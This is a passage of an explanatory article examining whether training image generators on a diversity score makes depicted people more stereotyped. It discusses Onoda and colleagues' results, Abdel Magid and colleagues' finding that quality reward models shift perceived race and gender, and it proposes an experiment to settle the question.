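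Much of the improvement also comes from differences between occupations. The average number of different race labels among the 16 pictures for an occupation rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. All five races appeared for 19% of occupations after training, up from 9%, but would appear for 86% if the generator produced each race with equal probability. Someone who asks only for pictures of ecologists will therefore see a smaller change than the pooled score suggests.

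Onoda and colleagues describe the labels as automatic estimates of perceived attributes, not self-identified attributes or human annotations. They say that they optimise coverage of predefined categories, not fairness in a broader social sense. The labels have no category for people whom viewers would see as Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial, so the reward does not encourage the generator to depict them.

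### Whether training made the figures more typical

Onoda and colleagues don't measure how much people within each group differ, or whether their features become exaggerated. Some of their other results are relevant but not conclusive.

Increasing the number of pictures in each set from 5 to 13 raised the CLIP score from 0.664 to 0.703, but slightly lowered the FairFace score, from 0.773 to 0.759, and the Qwen score, from 0.642 to 0.629. Beyond a certain point, the generator was improving only on CLIP's score. That improvement could come from exaggeration or from some detail that viewers wouldn't notice. The differences are small and come from single runs.

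A second clue is that the evaluators agreed with each other more after training. On race, Cohen's kappa between pairs of evaluators rose from 0.37–0.45 to 0.49–0.56. Onoda and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement is real, but agreement would probably also rise if the new figures were more stereotypical and therefore easier to label.

But kappa can rise even if the faces are no easier to label, because the groups are better balanced. Suppose two classifiers each label 80% of faces correctly, whichever of two groups a face belongs to, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of faces. If 90% of the faces belong to one group, much of this agreement is expected by chance, and kappa is 0.17. With equal groups, kappa is 0.36. A higher kappa is therefore weak evidence for or against the faces being easier to label.

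Outright caricatures are less likely because the training penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, and can only reinforce kinds of pictures that the generator already produces occasionally. The generator can still lose variety by producing its most typical figures more often. The penalty may also matter little in practice, since the results were similar without it.

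The most informative comparison would be with another version that Onoda and colleagues trained, using a count-based reward. This reward gives each figure a single label and favours figures whose label is rare in the batch. A doctor whom CLIP only narrowly labels Black therefore gets the same reward as one it confidently labels Black. The count-based version improved the balance less, reaching 0.561 on race according to FairFace. If it also kept more variety within each group, developers would have to choose between balance and variety. The published results include no measure of variety for either version, and for the count-based version they give scores and label shares but no sample pictures.

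### Quality rewards that change people's race

Optimisation can change who appears in a picture without anyone intending it. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied *reward models*, programs that score generated images for quality or for how well they fit the prompt. These included ImageReward and HPS, both trained on people's rankings of generated images, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. None of these models measures diversity, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer optimises for it.

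The three generators in the experiment start from random noise and turn it into a picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted only the noise, in 100 small steps, to raise the picture's score. They wanted to know whether, when the prompt asked only for a doctor, a doctor who looked Asian at the start would still look Asian at the end.

The generators rarely draw such a doctor unless the prompt specifies one, so the researchers first had to search for suitable noise. They generated reference pictures for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, using prompts that named the group. They then adjusted the noise to make a neutral prompt produce a similar person, which didn't always work.

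The researchers labelled each picture with the nearest of eight group averages, which they calculated from CLIP's representations of self-identified people in the Chicago Face Database. Although those people identified themselves, a generated doctor is labelled only by its resemblance to them. The researchers make the same point, and add that "perception" here means the models' perception, not viewers'.

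When images were optimised for HPS, an average of 89.2% of those first labelled non-White ended up labelled White. The average was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images first labelled White overwhelmingly kept that label. Optimising for ImageReward also changed the label of more than 39% of the images of women to male.

One possible explanation is that the starting noise was fragile. The researchers had to search for noise that produced an Asian doctor, so almost any change might return the generator to the White doctor it usually draws. To test whether the direction of the change mattered, they reversed the optimisation, adjusting the noise to make the scores worse. The non-White figures then kept their labels more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other figures ended up labelled Black. Fragility is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although random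 changes of the same size would be a better comparison.

Abdel Magid and colleagues gave reward models sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score a picture higher when the person's gender matched that of most people in the job.

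Optimising for PickScore, another reward model, made pictures more sexual. The share that an automatic filter flagged rose by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Onoda and colleagues use PickScore as one of their checks that pictures are still good after diversity training, and it rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793. But a higher PickScore can come from a change in the people shown as well as from better pictures.

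The experiment also makes a good case for using perceived labels to detect a loss of diversity. A developer who looked only at HPS scores would see the pictures improve and miss that most of the Black doctors had disappeared. Counting perceived labels reveals the loss without anyone having to decide what race a generated doctor "really" is, because the count only tracks which group the figures resemble. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because a change in lighting or style can also move a picture closer to another group's average, and because CLIP was both one of the rewards and the basis of the labels.

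The labels work well as a detector here partly because none of the rewards was designed to change them. If a developer trains a generator on the same kind of label, the share of "Black" doctors can rise because the generator draws more Black doctors or because it draws them in a way that the classifier recognises more easily, and the labels alone can't show which happened.

### An experiment that could decide it

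These experiments make it plausible, but don't show, that optimising a diversity score makes generated people conform to an expected look. The reward that Onoda and colleagues use favours clear examples, and Abdel Magid and colleagues show how strongly optimisation can bring out preferences that a score's users never asked for. None of the experiments compares the people within each group before and after training on a diversity score.

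The existing pictures could provide a first answer. Based on FairFace's shares, the 3,200 test pictures include about 104 people labelled Black before the training and about 265 after it. Researchers could use a face model that played no part in the training to measure the average similarity within each set. If the 265 people resembled each other much more than the 104 did, that would be the first direct sign of narrowing. It wouldn't be conclusive, because both sets depend on FairFace's labels, which may miss atypical people.

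A full experiment would train several versions of one generator for the same number of steps:

| Version | What the training rewards | If the conformity objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Image quality only | Little change in how typical the figures are |
| Count | Figures whose label is rare in the batch | Fewer ambiguous figures, but little exaggeration |
| Max@K | The clearest example of each group | More typical figures and less variety within groups |
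| Max@K plus variety | The clearest examples, and differences between people with the same label | Less narrowing than with Max@K alone |

Viewers who don't know which version made a picture would label each figure and rate how typical it looks of the group. Researchers would then compare equal numbers of figures per group, using both the ratings and a general face model. The control could contain very few Black doctors, so researchers should also have the original generator draw doctors from prompts that name each group. Photographs of consenting real people would show how much variety to expect. People from each group should look at whole sets of pictures, since they may notice a narrow range of clothes or hairstyles that a face model does not measure.

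Saving each version at several points during training would also help. If viewers keep rating the figures as more and more typical after the shares of the groups stop changing, better balance can't explain the increase.

For a quicker test, researchers could start with the generated nurse who looks Filipino but whom most strangers take for Latina, and adjust the noise to raise CLIP's probability for "Asian". If she gradually turned into someone who looks Korean or Chinese, the reward would favour one kind of Asian appearance over another. This would show which way the reward pushes, but not how far a generator moves when it trains on thousands of pictures.

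Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because Onoda and colleagues have released their code and each of their main training runs took about 19 to 23 hours of processor time on the kind of chip that AI companies commonly use. A negative result would be useful too. If viewers rated the figures from the Max@K version as no more typical than before, and the variety within groups held steady, then training on the score at this strength wouldn't have made the pictures more stereotyped, even though the score counts only people who look typical of their group.
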